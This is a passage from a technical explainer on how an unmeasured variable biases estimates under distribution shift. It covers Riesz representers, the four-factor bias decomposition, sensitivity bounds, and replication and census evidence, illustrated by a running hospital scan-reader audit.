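The formula has the same form as the one for the error of a doubly robust estimator, which *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) derives for any pair of wrong weights and wrong predictions. The short versions are one such pair, so double robustness can protect against leaving a variable out of one model. If the auditors had severity data for both hospitals and used it only in the outcome model, or only in the weights, the doubly robust estimate would be 44%. But if they never measured severity, neither model can include it.

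When U has only two values, the bias can also be written as

$$\theta - \theta_s = \sum_x q(x)\,\big[g(x,1) - g(x,0)\big]\,\big[q(U{=}1 \mid x) - p(U{=}1 \mid x)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much U changes the outcome, and the second is how much more common U = 1 is in the target than in the source among cases with the same X. For the hospitals, the sum is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.124.

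In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) prove a similar result for applying a trial's findings to a wider population. Their first factor is how much U changes the treatment's effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points more in patients who take it reliably. If 90% of trial patients do so, compared with 60% of similar patients in the country, the analyst will overstate the drug's average effect by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. Asiaee and colleagues assume that the effect changes linearly with U, which is always true when U has only two values.

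Their version also shows that omitting a variable can bias one estimate and not another. A variable that raises blood pressure by the same amount with and without the drug cancels out of the treatment effect. Omitting it would still bias an estimate of average blood pressure if, among patients with the same X, it were more common in the target than in the trial.

### The Riesz representer

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove the formula for a large class of quantities, of which a target average is only one. Each is a linear function of the outcome model, which means, for example, that doubling every prediction doubles the answer. Write m(γ) for the answer that an outcome model γ would give. The Riesz representer is the one weight function α for which

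$$m(\gamma) = E_P[\,\alpha\,\gamma\,] \quad \text{for every } \gamma.$$

The Riesz representer α is named after the mathematician Frigyes Riesz, whose representation theorem guarantees that α exists when m is continuous. The weights given by α depend on the quantity being estimated. For a target average, $m(\gamma) = E_Q[\gamma]$, *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) gives the density ratio as the representer.

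| Quantity | Riesz representer |
|---|---|
| Average outcome in the target | $q(x)/p(x)$ |
| Average effect of a yes-or-no treatment D | $1/\Pr(D{=}1 \mid x)$ for treated cases, $-1/\Pr(D{=}0 \mid x)$ for untreated ones |
| Average effect of slightly raising a continuous treatment d | $-\partial_d \log f(d \mid x)$, where f is the density of d given x |

Continuity is a stronger condition than overlap. For a target average, it requires the average squared weight, $E_P[w^2]$, to be finite. For example, if both populations are normal and the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the average squared weight is infinite even though the weight is finite at every x.

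The general theory also explains uLSIF, an earlier method for estimating the density ratio. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the representer as the function that minimises $E_P[\alpha^2] - 2m(\alpha)$. For a target average, this is $E_P[\alpha^2] - 2E_Q[\alpha]$, which is twice the uLSIF objective without its penalty. The residual correction also applies to the other quantities. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) describes this correction as an importance-weighted estimate of the bias from using the outcome model alone.

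Since the short representer is always an average of the long one, the bias formula has the same form in other fields. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the gender wage gap in the United States, using data in which some people's wages are missing. The weight is one over the product of two probabilities: that a person with characteristics X belongs to a given sex, and that someone of that sex with those characteristics has a recorded wage.

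Suppose a quarter of the women whose characteristics are equally common among men have a recorded wage. Each recorded wage then gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8. Now suppose an unmeasured factor divides these women into two equal groups, with recorded wages for 40% of one group and 10% of the other. The long weights, which account for this factor, are 5 and 20. Four-fifths of the recorded wages come from the first group, so the average long weight is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8, the same as the short weight. If the factor also affects pay, giving all the recorded wages a weight of 8 biases the estimated wage gap.

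Lin and colleagues apply the formula to distribution shift, with the density ratio as the representer and a model's loss as Y. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' example of a shifted population, the distribution of the measured variables changes but the overall distribution of U does not. Lin and colleagues allow both to change, as happens between the two hospitals.

### Why the estimators agree

With unlimited data, the auditors get the same wrong answer, 31.6%, from weighting, from averaging the outcome model's predictions over Q's scans, and from the doubly robust estimator.

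This agreement is useful evidence that the auditors have modelled scanner type correctly, because a poor form for the weights or the outcome model would probably have made the estimates differ. But the agreement can't show whether omitting severity biases the estimates, because all three estimators assume covariate shift given X.

Checking that the weights balance the data would not have revealed the problem either. After weighting, 80% of the audit scans are portable, the same as at Q. The share from severely ill patients rises only from 30% to 36%, compared with 70% at Q, but the auditors can't check this because they don't have data on severity.

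Weighting on scanner type still helped. The unweighted estimate of 25% was 19 points too low, and weighting removed 6.6 of those points. Huang, citing earlier work, writes that adjusting for some of the relevant variables is usually better than adjusting for none. However, partial adjustment can also make the estimate worse. Suppose instead that hospital Q uses portable machines for convenience, so that only 10% of its portable scans come from severely ill patients, and that 20% of its standard scans do, the same share as at P. The true error rate at Q would then be 22%, so the unweighted estimate would be 3 points too high and the weighted one would be 9.6 points too high.

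### When omission does no harm

The bias formula gives zero in either of the two situations, mentioned earlier, in which the auditors could ignore severity. In the first, U has the same distribution in both populations among cases with the same X, so $w = w_s$. In the second, U does not affect the average outcome once X is known, so $g = g_s$.

Measured variables can account for much of the difference in an unmeasured one, which is why the words "with the same X" matter. Huang's main example is a set of American job-training experiments from the late 1980s. The original study named motivation as a possible omitted variable, since motivated people might be more likely to take part and might also benefit more. The surveys didn't measure motivation directly, but they recorded education and previous earnings, which are probably related to it. If weighting on those variables evened out most of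 the difference in motivation, omitting motivation would cause little bias.

The bias can also be zero when neither condition holds. Suppose U is a three-level severity score and there are no other variables. The levels are equally common in the source, while the target has 40% at the lowest level, 20% in the middle and 40% at the highest. If the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the average is 20% in both populations. U affects the outcome and its distribution differs between the populations, but the target's extra mild cases offset its extra severe ones.

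### More data and retraining

Auditing more scans narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. With plenty of unlabelled scans from Q and 50 audited scans from P, the doubly robust estimate would typically have a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 47%, which contains the true rate of 44%. With 10,000 audited scans, the interval would be about 30.5% to 32.7%, which excludes the true rate and understates the auditors' uncertainty.

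The short weights also make P look more like Q than it is. Since $w_s$ averages over differences in w, its average square is smaller, at 1.36 compared with 2.06 for the long weights. The effective size of 1,000 audit scans therefore appears to be 735, but would have been 486 if the auditors had measured severity and weighted on it.

Omitted variables also undermine weighted training. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study a linear model in which a hidden cause, distributed differently in source and target, affects both the inputs and the outcome. They show that the best linear predictor generally also differs between source and target, and that Shimodaira's weights do not correct for this.

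A version with one input shows why. Let X = U + V and Y = X + U + noise, where U, V and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0, and V has variance 1. An analyst who sees only X will use it partly as a clue to U. If U has variance σ², the best prediction of Y is X multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}.$$

With σ² = 4 in the source and σ² = 1 in the target, the best slope is 1.8 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The line with slope 1.8 gives the correct source average of Y at every x, so it remains the best fit whatever weights the analyst puts on x. X has variance 2 in the target, so this line's mean squared error there is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18 higher than that of the best target line. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, weighting helped because it changed which part of the curve the line followed. Here the relationship between X and Y differs in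 the target, and the source inputs and outcomes contain no information about the target relationship.

### The four factors of the bias

Chernozhukov and colleagues split the bias into four factors:

$$\theta - \theta_s = \rho \; C_Y \; C_D \; S.$$

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between the two errors, $g - g_s$ and $w - w_s$. The others are

$$C_Y^2 = \frac{E_P[(g-g_s)^2]}{E_P[(Y-g_s)^2]}, \qquad C_D^2 = \frac{E_P[(w-w_s)^2]}{E_P[w_s^2]}, \qquad S^2 = E_P[(Y-g_s)^2]\;E_P[w_s^2].$$

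For the hospitals, they multiply to 0.991 × 0.357 × 0.717 × 0.488 = 0.124.

$C_Y$ measures how much U improves the outcome model. Its square is the share of the variation left unexplained by X that U would explain. Here $C_Y^2$ is 0.128, so severity accounts for about 13% of the variation in errors within each type of scanner. This share is modest, even though severe illness triples the error rate on both types. Because Y is 0 or 1 for each scan, most of its variation would remain unpredictable even if the auditors knew how ill every patient was.

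$C_D$ measures how much U changes the weights. Its square is the proportional increase in the average squared weight from adding U, which is 2.06/1.36 − 1 = 0.51. Unlike $C_Y$, $C_D$ can exceed 1, because a group that is rare in the source may be common in the target and need a very large weight.

Different papers express this strength on different scales. Chernozhukov and colleagues also use U's share of the average squared long weight, which is 0.698/2.058 = 34% here. Huang uses U's share of the long weights' variance, which is 0.698/1.058 = 66%. Both figures describe the same omitted variable, so an analyst has to check which definition a paper uses before using its values.

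The correlation ρ measures how consistently the errors in the weights and the predictions vary together. A negative ρ means the short estimate is too high. The three-level severity score above has ρ = 0 because the weights are too low at both ends of the scale, while the predictions are too high at one end and too low at the other. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome. The treatment depends on the square of the variable and the outcome depends on the variable itself, so the errors are uncorrelated and the bias is zero.

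The correlation of 0.991 in the hospital example is so high because severity has only two levels, which makes the two errors perfectly correlated within each type of scanner. The overall correlation is slightly below 1 only because the relative sizes of the errors differ between standard and portable scans. A real omitted variable with many levels, or several omitted variables together, could produce a much lower correlation.

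The auditors can estimate both parts of the scale S, which is the root-mean-square error of the short outcome model multiplied by the root-mean-square short weight, or 0.419 × 1.166 = 0.488. A measured variable that predicts the outcome well reduces the error, leaving less variation for U to explain. A large measured difference between the populations increases the root-mean-square weight. Weak overlap in the measured variables therefore makes an estimate less precise and, if the other three factors are fixed, also increases the bias from an unmeasured variable.

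The auditors could have calculated S from their original data, but the other three factors depend on the long weights and the long outcome model. Without a record of severity, they would have to use sensitivity analysis to judge how large those factors might plausibly be.

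## How large could the bias be when the variable is never measured?

Even without a record of severity, the auditors can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far their estimate of 31.6% could be from the truth for an omitted variable U of a given strength. The result depends on how they define strength. They can limit U's average effect on the weights and predictions, or its effect on any single weight.

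### Limiting the average strength

Chernozhukov and colleagues bound the bias, ρ C_Y C_D S, by replacing the first three factors with the largest values that the analyst considers plausible, marked here with bars:

$$|\theta - \theta_s| \;\le\; \bar\rho\;\bar C_Y\;\bar C_D\;S.$$

Suppose the auditors guess the strength of severity correctly, with C_Y = 0.357 and C_D = 0.717, and cautiously leave ρ at its maximum of 1. The bias is then at most 0.357 × 0.717 × 0.488, or 12.5 percentage points, and the error rate at hospital Q lies between 19.1% and 44.1%. The true rate of 44% is close to the upper end because the actual value of ρ is 0.991. The interval extends just as far below the estimate because the auditors don't know the direction of the bias.

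An analyst with no opinion about how strongly U affects the outcome can set C_Y to 1. For the hospitals, the bound on the bias is then 35 points, and the interval runs from −3.4% to 66.6%. An error rate can't be negative, so the formula allows values that no omitted variable could produce. Chernozhukov and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with bounded outcomes, and suggest cutting the interval off at the limits that hold without any assumptions. They also prove that the bound is as tight as possible in a model where the unexplained variation in both a continuous treatment and the outcome is normal with constant variance.

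### Limiting every weight

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how much U can change the odds that a person receives a treatment. In distribution shift, the corresponding odds are that a case comes from the target and not the source. These odds are proportional to the density ratio, so the model can be written as a limit on the weights, as Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies*, do:

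$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{w(x,u)}{w_s(x)} \;\le\; \Lambda \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } u.$$

With Λ = 1, U has no effect on the weights. In the hospital example, the ratio is smallest for mildly ill patients on portable scanners, at 0.67/1.6 = 0.42, and largest for severely ill patients on standard scanners, at 1/0.4 = 2.5. The smallest correct value of Λ is therefore 2.5.

The highest error rate that this allows at Q depends on the ratio $r = w/w_s$. This ratio must lie between 0.4 and 2.5, and it must average 1 within each scanner type because the short weight is the average of the long weights. The error rate is highest when as many errors as possible have r = 2.5 and as many other scans as possible have r = 0.4. If every scan has one of these two values, a share 1/(Λ + 1), or 28.6%, must have r = 2.5, since 0.286 × 2.5 + 0.714 × 0.4 = 1.

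On portable scanners, the model errs on 36% of scans. If errors on 28.6% of scans have the high ratio of 2.5 and errors on the other 7.4% have the low ratio of 0.4, the error rate at Q could be as high as 0.286 × 2.5 + 0.074 × 0.4 = 74.4%. On standard scanners, the model errs on 14% of scans, and all of these errors can have the high ratio, so the error rate could be as high as 14% × 2.5 = 35%. The maximum overall error rate is therefore 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 74.4% = 66.5%.

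Setting r = 0.4 for every error gives the minimum. The error rates fall to 5.6% and 14.4%, and the overall rate is 0.2 × 5.6% + 0.8 × 14.4% = 12.6%.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that the data and the limit on Λ together rule out no value between them. They rely on r averaging 1 within each scanner type. If the auditors only rescaled the weights to average 1 overall, the interval would widen to 6.9–74.3%. When Y is continuous, in the worst case the high ratio applies to outcomes above a certain quantile at each x, so an analyst can estimate the bounds with quantile regression. Dorn and Guo used this approach to obtain sharp bounds in 2023.

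### How Λ limits C_D

A limit on every weight also limits the average change in the weights. Since r lies between 1/Λ and Λ, the product $(r - 1/\Lambda)(\Lambda - r)$ is never negative. Multiplying it out gives

$$r^2 \le \left(\Lambda + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) r - 1.$$

Averaging over source cases with the same x, where r averages 1, gives

$$E_P[(r-1)^2 \mid x] = E_P[r^2 \mid x] - 1 \;\le\; \Lambda + \frac{1}{\Lambda} - 2 = \frac{(\Lambda-1)^2}{\Lambda}.$$

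The error in the short weight is $w - w_s = w_s(r-1)$. Multiplying both sides by $w_s^2$, averaging over x and dividing by $E_P[w_s^2]$ therefore gives

$$C_D^2 \;\le\; \frac{(\Lambda-1)^2}{\Lambda}.$$

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove the same limit for average treatment effects, and tighter ones that use the observed data. For Λ = 2.5, the limit on C_D² is 0.9, and the actual value for severity is 0.51. C_D² reaches the limit only if every long weight is at one of its two extremes.

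The following table compares the intervals for the hospitals. The true error rate is 44%.

| What the auditors assume | Error rate at Q |
|---|---|
| Correct C_Y and C_D | 19.1% to 44.1% |
| Correct C_D, no limit on C_Y | 0% to 66.6% |
| Λ = 2.5 | 12.6% to 66.5% |
| Correct C_Y, and C_D at the limit for Λ = 2.5 | 15.0% to 48.2% |

### Average or worst case?

Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that a limit on every weight is a stronger assumption than the analyst needs, because the bias depends only on averages. A few extreme weights can make Λ very large even when U hardly matters. Suppose severity were normally distributed and, for each scanner type, its mean were 0.1 standard deviations higher at Q than at P. The ratio r would then have no upper limit, so only Λ = ∞ would be correct, and that allows any error rate from 0% to 100%. But C_D² would be about 0.01, so the bias could not exceed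 4.9 points even with C_Y set to 1.

The main attraction of Λ is that an analyst can use the same value to bound an average outcome, an average treatment effect or the effect on the treated. C_D means something different for each quantity, so the analyst has to judge it afresh each time. For example, Λ = 2.5 limits C_D² to 0.9 for an average treatment effect but to 0.225 for the treatment coefficient in a partially linear model, which adds a constant treatment effect to a flexible function of the other variables. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend Dorn and Guo's sharp bounds to anyone who believes the worst-case limit. They suggest that others can use Λ as a rough guide to plausible values of C_D.

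Huang and colleagues also write that the marginal sensitivity model tends to give intervals that are too wide, and they prefer a model that limits the variance of the long weights. In the hospital example, however, their variance-based formula gives a maximum bias of 35 points, the same as setting C_Y to 1, and the resulting interval is wider than the one for Λ = 2.5. The interval from 19.1% to 44.1% is much narrower mainly because its calculation also limits how well severity predicts the model's errors.

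### Choosing the numbers

The data do not reveal Λ, C_Y or C_D. One way to proceed is to calculate how strong U would have to be to change a conclusion, and then judge whether any real variable could be that strong. Chernozhukov and colleagues report a robustness value, which sets two shares equal: U's share of the outcome variation that X leaves unexplained, and U's share of the average squared long weight. The robustness value is the smallest common share that could change the conclusion when ρ is 1. Ignoring sampling error, it is

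$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{K^4 + 4K^2} - K^2\right),$$

where K is the bias needed to change the conclusion, divided by S.

Suppose hospital Q will stop using the scan reader if its error rate is above 40%. The estimate of 31.6% is 8.4 points below that limit, so K = 0.084/0.488 = 0.172 and the robustness value is 15.8%. A variable with both shares below 15.8% could not push the error rate above 40%. Severity explains 12.8% of the remaining variation in errors, but it accounts for 34% of the average squared long weight, and it pushes the rate above 40%. An analyst therefore has to compare both shares with the robustness value.

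Chernozhukov and colleagues apply these tools to the effect of 401(k)s, tax-deferred retirement savings plans that only some American employers offer. In a 1991 survey, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not. Adjusting for income, age, education and five other variables reduced the difference to between $8,000 and $9,000. But firms that offer plans may differ in other ways that affect their workers' savings, and the survey did not record these differences.

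| | Partially linear model | Nonparametric model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | $9,002 | $7,949 |
| 95% confidence interval without omitted variables | $6,271 to $11,733 | $5,509 to $10,388 |
| Robustness value, allowing for sampling error | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Largest bias in the employer-matching scenario | $4,196 | $4,516 |
| Range of effects in that scenario | $4,808 to $13,196 | $3,452 to $12,460 |
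| Same range, allowing for sampling error | $2,497 to $15,582 | $1,383 to $14,630 |

In this scenario, employers match their workers' contributions, often up to 5% of salary. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that the omitted firm characteristics explain as much variation in assets as three years of the maximum match would, which is about 4% of the variation that the measured variables leave unexplained. They also assume that these characteristics explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Both figures are below the robustness values, so the estimated effect stays positive even after allowing for sampling error.

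Another way to choose the numbers is benchmarking, which compares U with a measured variable. The analyst removes the measured variable, refits the weights and the outcome model, and records how much each changes. In the 401(k) data, an omitted variable as strong as income could cancel the whole effect if ρ were 1, but one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues find it hard to imagine that unrecorded firm characteristics explain more about job choice than income does.

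The same exercise can suggest a value for ρ. None of the measured variables tested had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, and income's was 0.34 in the partially linear model. Under the bias formula, a variable as strong as income could produce a bias of roughly $10,200 with ρ = 1, but about $3,500 with income's own correlation. Assuming ρ = 1 can therefore make a result look much more fragile than a typical omitted variable would.

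In another example, benchmarking weakened the conclusion. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in the price of petrol reduces consumption by about 0.7%. A hidden variable explaining 1% to 2% of the remaining variation would have made the data compatible with no response, or with a reduction of 1.5%. The survey recorded income only in broad bands, yet these explained about 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% of that in consumption. Differences in income within each band could easily explain another 1% to 2%. By contrast, Bjelac and colleagues concluded that only an implausibly strong hidden variable could overturn their estimate of the gender wage gap.

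### When measured variables are a poor guide

Benchmarking against income bands is persuasive because the missing information is also about income. Usually the analyst has to assume that the hidden variable resembles the measured ones, but the dataset's designers may have missed something more important than anything they recorded.

In the hospital audit, using scanner type, the only measured variable, as a benchmark for U understates the bias. Adding scanner type raises the average squared weight from 1 to 1.36 and reduces the unexplained variation in errors from 0.1875 to 0.1754. If the auditors assume that U is exactly as strong as scanner type, Chernozhukov and colleagues' formulas give C_D² = 0.56 and C_Y² = 0.069. The largest possible bias is then 9.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 22.0% to 41.2%. It excludes the true rate of 44% because severity affects the errors nearly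 twice as strongly as scanner type does, although the two affect the weights about equally.

Nakakita and Hoshino (2026), in *Bayesian Robustness Values for Modern Causal Panel Estimators via Riesz Representations*, use measured variables to estimate a probability distribution for the strength of hidden ones. They rely on this distribution as a benchmark only if there are enough measured variables, the variables are measured at the same level of detail as the weights, and the distribution fits the measured strengths and plausibly extends far enough to cover the hidden variable. Otherwise, they treat the benchmark as exploratory and rely on robustness values and openly stated guesses.

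Measured variables also provide less information as benchmarks when they are correlated. By Nakakita and Hoshino's formula, ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Measurement error makes a benchmark look weaker than it is, so the possible bias from unmeasured variables looks smaller too. When Nakakita and Hoshino halved the reliability of the measurements in a simulation, the typical benchmark for the weights fell to 81% of its true strength. These checks can expose a poor set of benchmarks, but no check on measured variables can establish how strong an unmeasured one is.

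### Weighted regressions and clustered data

Many analysts weight their data and then fit a regression to it. Wainstein and Hazlett (2026), in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables*, simplify the sensitivity analysis by keeping the weights fixed and calculating how the regression would change if it included U. The bias then depends on the shares of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome that U explains in the weighted data. The approach works with any non-negative weights, including those from matching. The analyst doesn't have to imagine how U would have changed the weights, although anyone who had measured U would also have used it for weighting.

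Good weights remove the relationship between the treatment and each measured variable, so in the weighted data every measured variable seems to have no effect on the treatment. To use one as a benchmark, Wainstein and Hazlett therefore recompute the weights without it. They warn that the comparison can mislead if the new weights differ greatly from the originals. In one extreme constructed case, a hidden variable's share of the treatment variation was more than seven times as large under the original weights as under the recomputed ones.

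One illustration of the method uses data on 807 refugees from Darfur, 339 of whom had suffered direct violence. In a weighted regression, exposure to violence raised support for peace by 0.089 on the study's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.138. Gender was used as a benchmark because the militia targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden variable as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 0.069, which would still be statistically significant. An analysis with matched refugees was more sensitive to hidden variables. A hidden variable as strong as gender and age together in predicting attitudes, and twice as strong in predicting exposure, would reduce its estimate from 0.078 to 0.048, which would no longer be significant.

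Keeping the weights fixed can overstate robustness. Nakakita and Hoshino studied a Californian tobacco-control programme, which they estimate reduced sales by 15.6 packs per person. The robustness value for reducing the estimate to zero was 5.4% with fixed weights, but fell to 4.5% when they accounted for how the weights would change.

Huang and colleagues consider treatments that apply to whole groups, such as a certificate for excellent nursing that some American hospitals hold. Their data cover about 2.5 million emergency surgery patients but only 406 hospitals, 38 of them certified. Before adjustment, the adverse event rate was 32% at certified hospitals and 27% at uncertified ones. After weighting the certified and uncertified hospitals that were reasonably comparable, the rate was 1.7 percentage points lower at certified hospitals. The confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 0.1 points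 lower, so even a small bias could make it include zero.

An omitted variable can be a trait of the patients, such as how ill they are, or of the hospital, such as its general quality. Huang and colleagues prove that a hospital-level variable amplifies the bias from a patient-level one by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-R_V^2}$, where $R_V^2$ is the share of the weights' variance that the hospital-level variable accounts for once the analyst includes it. If that share is one half, the factor is about 1.4. The amplification occurs even if the hospital-level variable barely affects patients' outcomes, so Huang and colleagues advise analysts to prioritise balancing hospital characteristics.

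### Training and predicting for the worst case

The same limits can guide model training. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) lets measured variables affect a case's chance of entering the training sample to any degree, but limits the variation in that chance that they don't explain to a constant factor, Γ. The method then trains the model to minimise the largest average loss across all target populations within this limit.

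This largest average loss has a simple form. Applying the limit to r as before, with Γ in place of Λ, the worst case at each x gives a ratio of Γ to the largest 1/(Γ + 1) of the losses and 1/Γ to the rest. The worst average loss is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,(\text{average loss}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)(\text{average of the largest } 1/(\Gamma+1) \text{ of losses}).$$

With Γ = 1, this is ordinary training. As Γ grows, training puts more weight on the cases the model predicts worst. Sahoo and colleagues give statistical guarantees for this method and a version for neural networks.

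For example, suppose 80% of patients with a given record stay in hospital for 2 days and 20% stay for 12. Ordinary least squares predicts the average, 4 days. With Γ = 2, the share of long stays in the target could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and worst-case training predicts 6 days. The table shows the mean squared error of each prediction.

| Prediction | 10% long stays | 20% long stays | 40% long stays |
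|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 days | 18 | 20 | 24 |

Worst-case training reduces the largest possible error from 28 to 24, but it does worse if nothing has changed and much worse if long stays have become rarer. It suits an analyst who cares most about limiting the largest error.

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) applies the same model to choosing treatments. One of its criteria is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best decision. Suppose the average benefit of a treatment in the target could be between −1 and 3, and a hospital has to treat everyone or no one. Treating no one ensures that outcomes get no worse, but the hospital could miss a benefit of 3. Treating everyone could do harm of at most 1, so minimax regret favours treatment.

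Prediction intervals can also allow for U. Suppose Λ = 2.5 and a hospital wants a range that contains a new patient's length of stay 90% of the time. The analyst can choose a range that misses 4% of source cases after weighting on X. Since U can multiply any case's weight by at most 2.5, the range misses at most 4% × 2.5 = 10% of target cases. Jin, Ren and Candès used the marginal sensitivity model to construct prediction intervals for a treatment's effect on an individual.

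This protection need not widen the interval much when large errors are rare. If lengths of stay were normally distributed, a 96% interval would be only 25% wider than a 90% interval. Even with Λ = 10, the hospital would need a 99% interval, which is 57% wider than the 90% interval. With a finite sample, though, the analyst must estimate more extreme quantiles as Λ grows, using fewer cases.

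## How much of the shift in real data do measured variables explain?

An analyst who has outcomes from both populations can measure the bias that a sensitivity analysis can only bound. They adjust the source data for the measured variables, as if the target outcomes were missing, and then compare the result with the actual target average. Researchers have made such comparisons with repeated experiments, census records and advertising trials. The measured variables usually explained only part of the difference in average outcomes between the populations, and sometimes very little.

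### The same experiment at many sites

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses data from two large replication projects in which many research groups ran the same experiments on their own participants. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Because every site recorded the outcome, one site can serve as the source and another as the target.

The difference between two populations' averages splits into two parts:

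$$E_Q[Y] - E_P[Y] = \underbrace{E_Q[g_s(X)] - E_P[g_s(X)]}_{\text{covariate part}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_Q[Y - g_s(X)]}_{\text{conditional part}}$$

Weighting on X removes only the covariate part. For the scan reader, this is 6.6 of the 19 points between the error rates at hospitals P and Q, and the conditional part is the other 12.4. Jin and colleagues split the differences between sites' estimated effects in a similar way.

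Jin and colleagues found that the conditional part of the shift was too large to ignore. Confidence intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the target site's result less often than they should have. They also cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues, in which measured variables explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

Their main finding is that the size of the covariate part helps predict the size of the conditional part. The pattern appears only after standardising both parts. For the scan reader, this means dividing each part by the standard deviation of the quantity it averages. The short outcome model predicts 14% for half of P's scans and 36% for the other half, so its standard deviation is 11 points and the covariate part is 6.6/11 = 0.60 standard deviations. The residuals have a standard deviation of 41.9 points, so the conditional part is 12.4/41.9 = 0.30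 standard deviations. Standardising therefore changes the conditional part from nearly twice the covariate part to half of it.

Across the replication studies, the standardised conditional shift was often no larger than the standardised covariate shift. If the auditors relied on this pattern, they would assume a conditional part of at most 0.60 × 41.9 = 25 points. The error rate at Q would then lie between about 6% and 57%, a range that includes the true 44%. Jin and colleagues used the measured shift to set the width of their confidence intervals, and report that these were reliable without being too wide.

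They explain the pattern with a model in which many small random changes make some kinds of people more common and others less so. Under this model, every average tends to move by a similar number of its own standard deviations, whether or not the variable was measured. A change with a single cause need not behave like this. Suppose hospital Q used portable machines for half of its scans, as P does, but its patients on each type of machine were still sicker. The measured shift would be zero, so the auditors would predict no conditional shift, but the error rate at Q would be 35%, 10 points above the audit's figure. Replication sites share a protocol and differ largely in who takes part, so the random model is more plausible for them than for a hospital that receives the most difficult cases.

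### Tables of people, trips and accidents

Conditional shift has also been the larger problem in many predictions from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from one place and tested them elsewhere, using five datasets from the US census and traffic records. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives 80%.

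They divided each drop using a third population, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both source and target. Its density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The calculation moves from the source to the target in three steps. It first changes the source's inputs to the shared inputs, then replaces the source's outcomes with the target's while keeping the inputs fixed, and finally changes the shared inputs to the target's. The scan reader's error rate rises from 25% to 29.0%, then to 40.5%, and then to 44%. The middle step is the conditional shift, which accounts for 11.5 of the 19 points, or 60%. Its share was 65% under the simpler split, so the shares depend somewhat on the method.

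The table shows some of the pairs that Liu and colleagues examined. The last column is the share of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains, across 22 algorithms with up to 200 settings each.

| Outcome | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | Target accuracy explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
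| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 50% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

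Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by sampling different proportions of each age group to produce a large covariate shift. Where conditional shift dominated, a model's accuracy on the source predicted its accuracy on the target much less well.

The 87.2% figure covers only pairs with large drops, so it does not show that conditional shift dominates nearly everywhere. Liu and colleagues also examined standard benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women. A model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model of the same kind could have, so the relationship between inputs and outcome was similar in both.

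Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) later included every pair, regardless of the size of the drop, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They used 51 parts of the United States and three census outcomes, which gives 51 × 50 × 3 = 7,650 shifts. They turned each row of the table into text for a language model to encode, trained a small network on the encodings, and then fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled cases from the target. For public health insurance, fine-tuning improved performance by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst conditional shift, but by only 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs. The other 2,050 pairs must have gained about 0.2 points on average.

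The benefit of a few target labels measures conditional shift only indirectly, since 32 labeled cases may be too few to correct a complicated shift. Still, the result suggests that the most harmful shifts affect a minority of pairs. The evidence is also narrower than the number of pairs suggests, because all 7,650 come from the same 51 places and one census survey.

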